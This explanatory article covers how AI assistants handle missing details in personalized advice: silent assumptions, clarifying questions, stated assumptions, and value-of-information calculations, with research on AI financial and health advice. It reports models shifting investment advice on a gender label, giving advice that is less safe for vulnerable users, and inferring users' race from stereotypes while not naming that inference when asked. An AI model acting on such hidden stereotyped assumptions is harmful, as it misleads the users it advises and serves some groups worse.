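# When AI assistants should assume, ask about, or show the parameters behind personalized advice

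## What personalized advice depends on, and three ways to handle what is missing

Personalized advice answers questions whose right answer differs from person to person. People want it about money, health, travel, work and children, and many now ask AI assistants, which are conversational programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, built on large language models. A human adviser would usually begin with an interview. An assistant often has only a sentence or two from the user. It can assume what the user left out, ask about it, or answer in a way that shows what is missing.

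A parameter here is any fact, preference, forecast or value judgment that a piece of advice depends on. An underspecified request leaves out at least one parameter that could change the right answer. Such requests are common. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to convey complete instructions through a chat interface and succeeded only 34% of the time. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that more training will not solve this problem, because the information goes missing only when the user writes the request. For example, a model could know everything about consumer credit and still not know what a particular user pays on a loan.

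### Should I pay off debt or invest?

Suppose a person has $10,000 to spare and asks an assistant whether to pay off debt or invest. The answer could depend on at least five things: the interest rate on the debt, the return on the investment, how much the person has in emergency savings, their attitude to risk, and how long the money can stay invested.

The interest rate alone can decide whether a user should pay off debt before investing. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Credit* release put the average US credit card rate at 21.19% in August 2026, and the average rate on a five-year loan for a new car at 7.54%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's page for investors, *Pay Off Credit Cards or Other High Interest Debt*, recommends paying off all credit card debt before investing, along with any other debt that has an interest rate of about 8% or more and no tax advantage. A user who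 mentions only "debt" could therefore have a rate far above that threshold or slightly below it.

Emergency savings matter because money sent to a lender is hard to get back. If the car breaks down a month later, a user with no savings may have to borrow again, perhaps at a credit card's rate. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, recommends in *Financial Foundations* keeping an emergency fund where the saver can reach it at any time without penalty, which rules out using that money to repay the loan or buy shares.

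The other three parameters are related. *Navigating Finances*, from Canada's investment regulator CIRO, says that repaying debt has a guaranteed benefit, while an investor can only hope for one. A higher expected return therefore doesn't settle the question by itself. Someone who would panic and sell after a bad year, or who needs the money for a house in two years, has good reason to repay the debt. CIRO also points out that people can split the money and do both, an option that is easy to miss from the wording of the request.

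In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on almost exactly this question and recruited finance professionals to write profiles of people who might ask it. The profiles show how much two users can differ. One person has an income of $185,000, a mortgage, a car loan, no card debt and $85,000 in savings, so the choice is fairly close and a mistake is affordable. Another, whose profile accompanies a question about a small inheritance, is a father of two who earns $18,000 a year from irregular gig work, owes $3,500 on credit cards and has no savings. Without seeing his profile, the model told him to put the full amount into a savings account or money market fund while he thought, and addressed the high-interest debt only in its second step. Kempermann and colleagues count the first step as harmful because the card costs over 20% a year and savings earn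 about 4%. That seems a little harsh, since the reply went on to recommend clearing the card and a man with no savings needs some cash. Still, no sensible adviser would give these two people the same first instruction.

The same researchers asked ten people with professional experience in financial advice to rank fourteen personal details by how much they matter for safe advice about debt. Income came first, followed by existing debt, savings, family situation and health. A hundred regular users of AI models ranked the details by how likely they would be to mention them, and also put income, debt and savings at the top. But nearly all of the details are facts a user could enter on a form. The list omits attitude to risk, time horizon and expected return, so a user could disclose all fourteen details and still leave the request underspecified.

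### Four kinds of parameter

It helps to sort parameters by who, if anyone, has the answer.

Some of these parameters are facts the user knows or can look up in a minute. The interest rate on the debt is on the last statement, and the savings balance is in a banking app.

Other parameters are preferences, which the user may not have formed. Attitude to risk is the standard example. Someone who has never seen an investment lose a third of its value has little experience to draw on when asked how they would react, and may give whatever answer sounds prudent. Other preferences are clearer to the user. People who lie awake over what they owe, whom CIRO mentions, know quite well how they feel about debt. Preference elicitation, the set of methods for finding out what a person wants through questions or choices, exists largely for preferences that people are less sure of.

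Some parameters are forecasts of values that nobody knows yet. In December 2025, the professional forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's Livingston Survey expected the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to be at about 6,910 at the end of June 2026. In the June survey, they expected 7,500 for the same date. The increase of about 8.5% is more than a year's interest on the average new car loan. If an assistant asks a user with $10,000 what the stock market will do, the user is unlikely to know better than these forecasters.

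The last kind, value judgments, concerns what ought to count, such as whether the $10,000 should go toward the user's own debts while a sister is struggling with hers, or whether it is acceptable to earn a return from tobacco companies. The user has to weigh one aim or person against another, and knowing their own risk tolerance won't settle the question. None of the five parameters listed earlier is a value judgment. This is typical, because the user asks on the assumption that the money is meant to make them better off.

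Decision analysts make similar distinctions. *Different types of uncertainty in nuclear emergency management* (2020) sorts uncertainties partly by what can be done about them. Analysts use probability for chance events such as the weather. Where knowledge is lacking, they gather evidence and check whether the plausible explanations would lead to different decisions. For questions of value, such as how much extra cost a given cut in radiation exposure justifies, the paper considers modelling unhelpful and recommends deliberation. This division also works well for personalized advice, such as help with a household budget.

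Parameters often combine more than one kind. The rate on a variable-rate loan is a fact today but a forecast for next year, and the answer to "When will you need the money?" combines a plan (retire at 65) with a forecast (no layoff before then). Splitting such a parameter in two is usually worthwhile, because what an assistant can learn by asking depends on the kind. A user can tell it the current rate on a debt, and it needs to ask nothing more about that rate. But if it asks what return the user expects, the answer is an opinion that adds nothing to its knowledge of the market, although it may reveal that the user is counting on 20% a year, which is useful to know for other reasons.

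Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the user may not know the missing information either. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how AI models go about everyday tasks, builds this into its simulated users. They reveal some facts when the model asks, never reveal others, and leave certain decisions to the model. Always asking would work only for the facts they reveal when asked.

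### Assume, ask or show

For any one missing parameter an assistant has three basic methods. Here is each of them applied to the $10,000.

- It can make a silent assumption, which means filling in a value without telling the user. "Pay off the debt first. Once it's gone, put your old monthly payment into a low-cost index fund."
- It can put a clarifying question, one whose purpose is to learn the missing parameter, and wait for the reply. "What interest rate are you paying on the debt? And how many months of expenses could you cover from savings?"
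- It can show the parameter, by telling the user which value it has filled in and how the advice would change with another. "I'm assuming this is credit card debt at around 20% and that you have some emergency savings, so I'd pay it off. If it's a low-rate student loan, investing may be the better use, and if you have no savings, set some of the money aside first."

The first and third replies make the same recommendation from the same assumptions, but they differ in whether a user with a low-interest student loan can tell that the advice was meant for someone in a different situation.

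In practice, assistants often use part of a method or combine two. They commonly state an assumption and then answer: "Assuming this is credit card debt, pay it off." The user can see the assumption and object to it, but has to work out alone whether a different one would change the advice. Assistants also give a provisional answer and then ask a question: "Most likely you should pay off the debt. What rate is it at?" A user in a hurry can stop at the answer, and one with an unusual loan can reply with the rate.

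In the third mixture, a conditional answer, the assistant says which option is best for which values of a parameter: "If the debt costs you more than about 8% a year, pay it off; if it costs less and you have emergency savings, consider investing." The user picks the branch that fits their rate, so the assistant doesn't need to guess the rate or ask for it. In an example from Song and colleagues, a parent asked how to limit a child's tablet use automatically. A Claude model asked which device the child had, while a GPT model gave instructions for several devices and left the parent to find the right one.

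Song and colleagues use five labels for how a model handles missing information, and these cover most of these methods. A model may ask and wait, answer while asking, go ahead with flagged assumptions, or go ahead with unflagged ones. The fifth label is for models that leave out the part of the answer that depended on the missing information, without saying so. In the debt case, such a model might explain how to invest and never address the debt. Conditional answers are not among the five and fit better under a separate heading in the same taxonomy, for replies that offer several options and a rule for choosing.

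OpenAI has also allowed such mixtures in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The version that *SpecEval* (2025) quotes permitted any combination of asking, stating assumptions and answering with a best guess.

### Choosing for each parameter

A single reply can reasonably treat each missing parameter differently. In answering the $10,000 question, an assistant could ask for the interest rate, state an assumption about emergency savings, give the investment return as a range, and make the recommendation conditional on whether the user could tolerate a bad year in the market. Song and colleagues' labels roughly assign one policy to each conversation, since the judge looks for the first missing fact that could change the result and classifies how the model responded to that one. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it is too coarse to describe good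 advice.

The same reply would also depend on many unstated assumptions: that the dollars are American, that the user isn't about to emigrate, and that the debt is legally theirs. Kirchhof and colleagues note that there is no limit to the context a user might have left out, whereas a form has a fixed number of blanks. No assistant can ask about or list all of it, so some unstated assumptions are unavoidable. The practical problem is choosing the few parameters worth asking about or mentioning.

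Parameters interact, so the order in which the assistant asks about them matters. Once the user says the debt is on a credit card at 21%, almost no plausible forecast of investment returns would change the advice. Had the assistant first asked about attitude to risk, it would have tried the user's patience with a question that the next answer made irrelevant. A conditional answer can also contain a silent assumption about another parameter. The 8% line, for example, makes sense only given some view of what investments return and how much a certain saving is worth compared with an uncertain gain. A user who picks the branch that fits their debt accepts that view without seeing it.

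### How each method can go wrong

A silent assumption fails when it doesn't fit the user and the user can't tell, because the reply reads just as well either way. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) warns that the error can then spread into later decisions. For example, Song and colleagues describe how a traveler who relies on public transport might book accommodation from an assistant's travel plan, then discover that the plan assumed a car. The user with the $10,000 might invest it and learn only after an emergency that the advice assumed savings they didn't have.

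Asking questions takes the user's time and effort, can annoy them, and requires them to give up some privacy. A user who wanted a quick answer may leave before getting one. If the user has not yet formed a preference, they may invent an answer on the spot, which the assistant will then treat as settled. The assistant may also ask for something it could have worked out from what the user had already written.

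Showing avoids both the hidden error and the wait, but it depends on the user reading what the assistant shows. A user may skip the line of assumptions and act on the recommendation, and is then no better off than if the assistant had assumed silently. If the assistant covers every parameter, the reply can become one of the bad extremes that Kirchhof and colleagues list, a vague or very long answer that tries to allow for everything, and the person with $10,000 still doesn't know what to do with the money. The displayed values may also influence the user. Someone who had no view about investment returns and reads "assuming 7% a year" may start to believe the 7% figure. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which a number shown first pulls a person's later estimate or choice toward it.

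## How to calculate whether a question is worth asking

A clarifying question helps the user only if some possible answer would change the advice. Decision analysts measure this with the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning a parameter before deciding. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in a 1961 book, and Ronald Howard did so in a 1966 paper. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI assistants that have to choose between asking and acting.

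### The formula

An assistant that doesn't ask has to choose an option without knowing the parameter. For each option, it should work out the utility (how good the result would be for the user) under every possible value of the parameter, then average those utilities, giving likelier values more weight. This average is written E[utility]. The assistant then recommends the option with the highest average, so the expected utility of not asking is the max over options of E[utility].

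If the user answers truthfully and exactly, the assistant can choose the best option for the parameter value they report. It doesn't know that value before asking, so to evaluate the question it averages the best option's utility over the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. This average is E[max over options of utility].

The gain from choosing after the answer instead of before it is the expected value of perfect information:

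EVPI = E[max over options of utility] − max over options of E[utility]

The assistant should ask when this number exceeds the question's burden on the user. If it has several possible questions, Dong and colleagues' method calculates the value of each, subtracts its burden, and asks the one with the highest result. It then updates the probabilities with the reply and repeats the calculation until no question's value exceeds its burden.

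The value of an answer can never be negative, because the assistant can always ignore it and recommend what it would have recommended anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for questions that change only what the assistant knows, not which options are available or how good each one is. Such a question is a bad idea only if the burden of asking it outweighs the value of the answer.

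### The $10,000 over one year

Suppose a user has $10,000 and wants to know whether to pay off debt or invest. For simplicity, this example covers one year and ignores risk and tax. The interest rate on the debt is either 4% or 20% a year, and the assistant doesn't know which. Investing the money would earn 6% on average, or $600, while repaying the debt would save $400 at the low rate or $2,000 at the high one.

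If a user's debt is equally likely to carry 4% or 20% interest, repaying it saves $1,200 on average, so an assistant that doesn't ask for the rate should recommend repaying. An assistant that asks will tell users with 4% debt to invest, which gains them $600, and users with 20% debt to repay, which saves them $2,000. The average benefit rises to $1,300, so the question is worth $100.

The $100 is the question's expected value. A user with debt at 4% interest gains $200 from being asked, while a user with debt at 20% gains nothing because the advice is the same either way. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) distinguishes expected value from the value that information turns out to have, and the assistant can calculate only the expected value before the user replies.

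Here is the same calculation for other odds.

| Chance that the rate is 20% | Repay without asking | Invest without asking | Ask, then choose | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,840 | $600 | $1,860 | $20 |
| 50% | $1,200 | $600 | $1,300 | $100 |
| 12.5% | $600 | $600 | $775 | $175 |
| 5% | $480 | $600 | $670 | $70 |

When the high rate is 90% likely, the question is worth only $20, because just one user in ten would get different advice. The question is worth most in the 12.5% row, where the rate is probably 4%, even though the assistant is most uncertain about the rate at even odds. In that row, repaying and investing are equally good, so learning the rate settles the choice.

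Now suppose the two possible rates are 8% and 20%. Both exceed 6%, so repaying is best either way and the question is worth nothing, even though the assistant is as unsure as before and the difference between $800 and $2,000 in yearly interest matters a great deal to the user. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) states the general condition that a new signal has decision value only if it makes some other action better than the one already chosen.

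*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 planning tasks in which a human or simulated operator knows facts that the AI model's records lack, and uses optimization software to calculate which of those facts matter. In one task, a candy maker's records hold an outdated price for glucose syrup. The correct price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the most profitable recipe stays the same, so a planner loses nothing by not asking. The correct price of maltose also lowers the profit, but it changes the most profitable recipe.

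So uncertainty alone does not justify a question, but many methods for deciding when to ask aim to reduce it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared such a method with one based on the value of information, using ambiguous factual questions and simulated users. With a small Llama model, the value-based method reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The uncertainty-based method asked as many as nine and stayed just below 0.54. The difference in correctness is slight, but the extra questions did not improve the answers.

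The amount at stake matters as much as the odds. A one-minute question costs 50 cents if the user's time is worth $30 an hour. With $10,000 at stake, the assistant should ask about the rate unless it is more than 99.75% sure that the rate is 20%. With $100 at stake, the question is worth $1 at even odds. If the high rate is 90% likely, the question is worth only 20 cents, so the assistant should answer without asking.

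A question is also less valuable when the user can easily correct the advice afterwards, for instance by objecting to a stated assumption before sending any money. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues changed their test so that users could correct a wrong answer, their method did slightly better with about 3.6 questions and corrections in total than it had with 5.6 questions.

This example can use dollars in place of utility only because it leaves out risk. For people who care about risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two ways to measure the value of information, by the rise in expected utility and by the most the person should pay for it.

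### Answers that may be wrong

The formula assumes the user's answer is correct, but users can misremember. To account for this, the assistant works out how each possible reply would change the probabilities and calculates the expected result of the best option under the new probabilities. It then averages these results, weighting each by the chance of getting that reply. This average minus the expected result of acting now is the expected value of sample information.

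Suppose again that the odds are even between 4% and 20%, and that users recall their rate correctly 80% of the time. A user who answers "about 4%" still has a 20% chance of owing at the higher rate. Repaying is the better choice whenever that chance is above 12.5%, so the assistant would recommend repaying after either reply, and the question is worth nothing. If users are right 95% of the time, a reply of "about 4%" switches the advice to investing, and the question is worth $60. The assistant would do better to ask for the rate on the user's last statement than to ask the user to recall it.

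### Questions that are valuable only together

The value of a single question is fairly easy to calculate. A series of questions is harder to value because each answer can change the value of the next question, and the number of possible sequences grows very fast. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) explain in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that analysts usually avoid this problem with a "myopic" calculation, which values each question as if it were the last one before the decision.

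This shortcut can miss questions that are useful only when asked together. Suppose the debt costs either 8% or 12%, and the lender charges either nothing or $300 for early repayment. The two possibilities in each case are equally likely, and the rate and fee are independent. Investing still earns $600. Repaying gains $850 on average, so it is the better choice if the assistant asks nothing. If the assistant learns only that the rate is 8%, repaying still gains $650 on average. If it learns only that there is a fee, repaying gains $700 on average. Neither answer alone changes the advice, so a myopic calculation values each question at zero.

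If the rate is 8% and there is a fee, however, repaying gains only $500 and the user should invest. Knowing this gains the user $100, and it happens a quarter of the time, so the two questions together are worth $25. They cost 50 cents each, or $1 in total, so they are worth asking. The assistant can save some effort by asking about the rate first and about the fee only if the rate is 8%.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, explain why any simple rule for picking questions one by one can fail. Many measures of usefulness have diminishing returns, meaning that each new observation helps less than the ones before it. For those measures, repeatedly picking the best next observation achieves at least about 63% of the best possible result. The value of information does not have diminishing returns in this sense, because it may take several observations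 to justify changing a decision.

Tang and colleagues found both kinds of interaction in a task about planning shared rides. A 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference on its own, but it mattered once the planner knew the other missing facts. An early deadline for one vehicle mattered a lot on its own but hardly at all once the planner knew the rest. For personal advice, a practical compromise is to check pairs among the four or five parameters most likely to matter. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks only one step ahead.

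### When most users want the same thing

An assistant with millions of users may have to base its probabilities on people in general. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model this situation mathematically in *When to Ask a Question*. In one example, a traveler wants an itinerary for an unfamiliar city, where visitors tend to prefer either museums and historical sites or restaurants and cafes. She may not know which type she is, but she can choose between two named places, and the assistant can infer something from her choice about what she would like for the rest of the trip.

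In the model, each user has n yes-or-no preferences that the request leaves out. A share α of users belongs to a cluster that starts with "no" to everything, and the other users start with "yes" to everything. Each preference then flips with probability p, which is less than one half. This p is the noise, or how often people depart from their type. The assistant knows α and p but not the user's cluster. It asks about k of the preferences, guesses the other n − k, and gets B of them wrong. The user's utility is

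U = n − k − B

so a question costs the user exactly as much as one correct guess is worth. This means that a preference the assistant asks about contributes nothing by itself, since the benefit of getting it right and the effort of answering cancel out. Utility is simply the number of correct guesses about everything else. A question can pay only through what the answer reveals about the other preferences.

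To maximize average utility, the assistant should infer the more likely value from the replies and use it for every remaining preference. With two equal clusters and ten preferences, an assistant that asks nothing gets five right on average. If it asks one question and copies the answer to the other nine, each copy is right with probability (1 − p)² + p². With no noise (p = 0), all nine are right. At p = 0.1 the average is about 7.4, and at p = 1/3 it is exactly five, so asking only breaks even. At higher noise, the assistant should ask nothing, because the user's answer predicts the rest too poorly. Adding only a second question never helps here, because its answer either agrees with the first or cancels it out, but a third can break the tie. Park and colleagues find that two or more questions can be best when there are 30 preferences and both the noise and the size of the majority are moderate.

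Unequal clusters change the result. Suppose 90% of users are in the "no" cluster, there are six preferences and there is no noise. If the assistant asks nothing and guesses "no" throughout, the majority gets a utility of 6 and the minority gets 0, for an average of 5.4. If it asks one question, it learns each user's cluster and every user gets 5. An assistant that maximizes average utility therefore won't ask the question, even though asking would raise the minority's utility from 0 to 5. With 30 preferences the question is worth asking, because the answer reveals the other 29 preferences instead of the other five.

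The same is true of the debt example. When 90% of users have the high rate, the question's average value of $20 comes entirely from the 10% with the low rate, who gain $200 each, while everyone else answers the question and gains nothing.

Whether it is fair to ask that of them is a value judgment, which Park and colleagues represent with a number, γ, for aversion to inequality. The assistant maximizes the average of U^(1−γ) / (1 − γ) across users. At γ = 0 this is ordinary average utility, and a higher γ gives more weight to users who do badly. In the six-preference example, γ = 1/2 is enough to make the question worthwhile, because asking it raises the average square root of utility from about 2.20 to about 2.24.

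Greater aversion to inequality (γ) doesn't always mean the assistant should ask more questions. With 25 preferences, equal clusters and p = 0.1, the best number of questions rises from four at γ = 2 to six at γ = 5, then falls to two at γ = 10. At very high γ, almost all that matters is avoiding a utility of zero, which a user gets when every guess is wrong. This is less likely with more guesses, and each question leaves one fewer guess. The assistant can instead protect the worst-off user by guessing a mixture of "yes" and "no". This result depends heavily on the assumption that the burden of a question equals the benefit of a correct guess.

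Park and colleagues also tried their approach on real preferences, using a dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as "yes" and the other eight as "no", and lowered the penalty for each question to 0.3 of the value of a correct guess. A decision tree chose the order of the questions, and the assistant guessed the most likely values for the remaining preferences. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. The best number rose to nine at γ = 5 and to all ten at γ = 10.

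This test shows that the best number of questions can depend on how much the designer cares about inequality, but it is weak evidence that fairness requires asking about everything. Every person in the data has exactly two favorites, so an assistant that asked nothing and guessed "no" ten times would make two mistakes per person and give everyone a utility of 8. Asking all ten questions gives everyone 7. The advantage of ten questions at γ = 10 therefore comes from the rule for filling in missing answers, which picks the most likely values rather than those that give the fairest result.

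### Where the probabilities and the price come from

All these calculations need a prior, meaning the probabilities the assistant assigns before the user answers, and a value for the user's time. A real assistant may have neither of these inputs, which textbook examples provide.

The language model can produce the prior itself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' program lists five guesses about what the user wants, scores how well each fits the conversation, and simulates how a user with each aim would answer. Dong and colleagues ask the model for probabilities directly. They found these fairly reliable for guessing an animal and less reliable for diagnosing an illness.

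Their results also suggest that poor probability estimates can make asking questions worse than never asking. In a test that combined both tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, their method scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, while the best alternative scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20 points, their method scored −0.96, whereas an assistant that never asked would have scored 0. A method that asks only when it calculates that the expected benefit exceeds the penalty should do at least as well on average as never asking, if its probabilities are right. Their method therefore probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

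Data about the average user aren't enough to calculate whether a question is worth asking. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated how much people like various features of an AI model's replies. For links, emoji, tables, hedging and bold text, tastes varied so much that many users had the opposite preference from the average user. These are small matters of style, but an assistant with data only on the average user would have no reason to ask about them. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) argues that people often cannot state a credible prior. It favors limiting maximum regret, which requires no prior. Maximum regret is the largest possible shortfall from the best choice.

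A wrong prior can do more harm when it makes the assistant too certain than when it makes it too unsure. If the assistant thinks the high rate is 90% likely when the odds are really even, it values the question at $20 instead of $100. It still asks, because the question costs only 50 cents, so the error does no harm. But an assistant that is certain of the 20% rate values the question at zero and never asks, whatever it costs, and each user with a 4% loan loses $200. If it is certain of the 4% rate, each user with a 20% debt loses $1,400. An assistant that is unsure when the answer is already clear loses only the 50 cents. When the stakes are high and the question is quick, it is better to err toward asking.

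That advice depends on the price being right, and 50 cents for a minute may be much too low, because some users will give up when they see a question. At even odds, asking brings the average user $1,300 and advising at once brings $1,200. If one user in ten leaves without an answer and lets the money sit idle, the average for asking falls to $1,170, and the assistant should have advised at once. If the price is too high, the assistant stops asking, and users who differ from the majority get advice that doesn't suit them.

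The burden of a question also varies from one user to another and from one hour to the next. Park and colleagues note that their model assigns every user the same penalty for a question, and Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study one person who oversees several AI agents at once. They prove that no ranking of questions that considers each agent separately is optimal, because each question delays the others waiting for the same person. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set part of the penalty by choosing how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within that limit carry no penalty, and longer ones carry a penalty proportional to the excess.

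## Where silent assumptions come from and whom they fit

An assistant that answers without asking still has to use some value for each parameter the user left out. Suppose a user with $10,000 asks whether to pay off debt or invest, and the reply treats the debt as a credit card balance. The assistant may have learned from its training data that people who ask this question usually have card debt. It may have picked up a clue, such as a remark about minimum payments. It may have saved a memory months ago, when the user complained about a card bill. Or its developer may have written a rule for requests that don't specify the kind of debt. The user sees the same reply in all four cases, but each source can lead to different errors.

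### The typical case

Language models learn to predict text, so when a request leaves out a detail, the reply tends to resemble what usually follows such requests in the training data. The model can therefore fill in a value that nobody chose or even noticed.

Financial advice is full of such values. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, collected requests from about 950 US adults and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Only 6% of the adults mentioned money they could reach quickly, but 84% of the replies did, largely because the model often recommends an emergency fund. The researchers also simulated people who followed the advice for life. GPT-5.2 set 31% of their saving rates at a multiple of 10%, and over 98% of their yearly withdrawals in retirement were 4% of their assets or less, in line with a rule of thumb popular among financial advisers.

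An emergency fund suits nearly everyone. The 4% rule is more doubtful, since almost no retiree in the economic model used for comparison would withdraw so little. The advice after a job loss was worse, because recommended spending fell by about half, roughly as much as income, even for people with plenty of savings.

Missing information explains only part of this. In one test, researchers added each person's age, income, savings and other details to the request and asked for exact amounts. The share of saving rates that were multiples of 10% fell from 31% to about 19%, but 92% of withdrawals were still at or below 4%. A user can therefore supply the relevant facts and still get the typical answer, which limits how much a clarifying question can achieve.

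Typical values fit the majority best. Park, Donahue and Raghavan showed that an assistant maximizing average benefit may keep guessing the majority's preference, which leaves everyone else worse off.

### Rules set by the developer

A developer can also choose a value deliberately and write it into the system prompt, the instructions an assistant receives before the user's message. Choukhmane and colleagues wrote a structured request of this kind to compare with ordinary people's requests. They specified expected investment returns, taxes and pension rules, and told the model to act as a professional adviser. For simplicity, they also described the person as single with no dependents.

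The structured request improved the advice. Spending followed income less closely, and round numbers became less common. But a single parent using a product with these instructions would get a plan for someone with no dependents.

Even interpreting a request takes many such rules. Some people in the survey gave an income without saying whether it was before or after tax, and the researchers' program treated it as after tax. A developer can find, test and change a written rule, but the rule applies to every user who leaves out the same detail, so one bad choice affects all of them.

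### The case for assuming

The best argument for filling gaps silently is that many people would do better following typical advice than they do now. Choukhmane and colleagues tested this against life cycle theory, economists' account of how people should save, spend and invest as their age and income change.

Each person in the survey was asked to write three messages to an AI model: a description of their finances, a request for spending advice, and a request for investing advice. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount. Assistants receive underspecified requests like these in practice.

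The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death or age 90. For each year of a simulated life, their program picked messages from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced any personal figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 replied in up to 200 words. A second model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then drew random changes in income, employment and investment returns, and moved on to the next year.

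About a third of the real respondents owned no shares, and shares made up around 30% of the average respondent's savings. Following the advice once would raise share ownership by 5 to 10 percentage points. In the lifetime simulation, nearly everyone owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and reduced their holdings after about age 45, as the theory recommends. More than a fifth of real respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, whereas almost all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

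These results are good evidence that an assistant can help people who have told it very little, but they probably overstate how well the advice would work in practice. The model that converted advice into amounts had access to each person's full finances, so it turned "keep three to six months of expenses" into a sensible number of dollars. A real user has to do that conversion alone. People in the simulation also follow the advice every year and cannot borrow, so the results don't show whether someone with card debt should pay it off first.

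The advice also contains an assumption about patience. The researchers found that, in a standard economic model, it is ideal only if a person values next year's well-being about 3% more than this year's. Economists normally assume that people value it less. Choukhmane and colleagues plausibly suggest that a high savings target might be useful if people tend to fall short of it. But a user who follows the advice exactly is acting on a preference they never stated and may not have.

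### Who gets different advice

Advice that improves the average can still serve some groups less well. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with messages from one group at a time, keeping the simulated people's luck the same. Messages from women led to $60,000 less wealth at age 60, on average, than messages from men. Messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to $46,000 less than messages from people who got them all right, and messages from people who had not used AI for financial advice before led to $100,000 less than messages from people who had. These gaps are roughly 4% to 6% of wealth. The model recommended fewer shares to women and to people with lower financial literacy, and less saving to people without AI experience.

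Some of this is reasonable, because an adviser should respond to what a client writes, and men mentioned stocks and investment strategies more often, while women more often mentioned debt and safe accounts. To separate the effect of gender from the effect of the message, the researchers added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman", chosen at random, to the 83% of respondents' messages that did not reveal the writer's gender.

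For messages written by women and labelled female, the model recommended holding 1.50 percentage points less in diversified shares in a single year than for messages written by men and labelled male. The content of the messages accounted for 0.96 points of the difference and the label for 0.54. The label's effect is hard to defend, because it appeared between messages that were otherwise identical. The model may have treated gender as evidence of the person's risk tolerance or job security, or it may have repeated a stereotype. Either way, it assumed something the user hadn't said.

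Labels for race had no detectable effect. The researchers warn that developers may have trained models to ignore explicit statements such as "I am Black", and that names or dialect could still have an effect.

The gender label's effect of half a percentage point is much smaller than the chance variation between replies. When the researchers sent the same message five times, the recommended percentage in shares typically varied by 6.5 points (the median standard deviation). But a consistent gap between men and women remains over many users and years, while chance variation tends to cancel out.

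### The case against assuming

Kempermann and colleagues looked for the people whom typical advice fits badly. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that contained no personal details. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for particular users, whose profiles professionals had written to represent low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as low income, chronic illness and isolation.

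Without a profile, o3 rated the replies at about 5, or "safe". For users with low vulnerability, it gave the same replies a 5 or 6. For users with medium vulnerability, its rating stayed about the same for financial advice but fell to about 4 for health advice. For highly vulnerable users, both ratings fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". This pattern held for all three models that gave advice.

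The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because the researchers did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts and used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each subject. The direction is more credible because scores for low-vulnerability users stayed the same or rose, so the judge didn't simply lower its rating whenever it was given details about someone's life.

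Users who say more about themselves may solve only part of the problem. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. With more facts, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but it remained about a point below the rating for a generic user. The results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention, since the two rankings largely agree.

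In this experiment, the advising model saw at most five of the fourteen facts in the profile, while the judge saw all of them, so fuller context may still work much better. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tested eight models that give advice about images. The models could often spot a visible hazard without knowing the user's background, but they fell back on generic advice, such as consulting a professional. Their scores rose on all five measures of safety when they had that background. A vulnerable user probably needs to disclose more than a sentence or two before the advice fits, and few people write that much unless asked.

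### Clues in the user's wording

An assistant can learn about users without asking, because people reveal a lot about themselves indirectly. For example, someone who mentions a pension is probably not 20. But many clues are stereotypes, which are wrong for many of the people they describe.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. The simulated users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or personality traits, some of which had a stereotypical link to an age group, gender, race or social class. To find out what the models had inferred, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something about the user from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text).

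After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe on Google's Gemma model classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", Meta's Llama model wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. But asking an assistant what it has assumed is a poor way to find out. When the simulated users asked directly what their race, gender, age or class was, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of replies.

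Stating a fact about oneself doesn't always stop a model from assuming otherwise. When simulated users gave their gender and then discussed interests associated with another gender, the probe on Llama predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Gemma also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often in its advice and stories.

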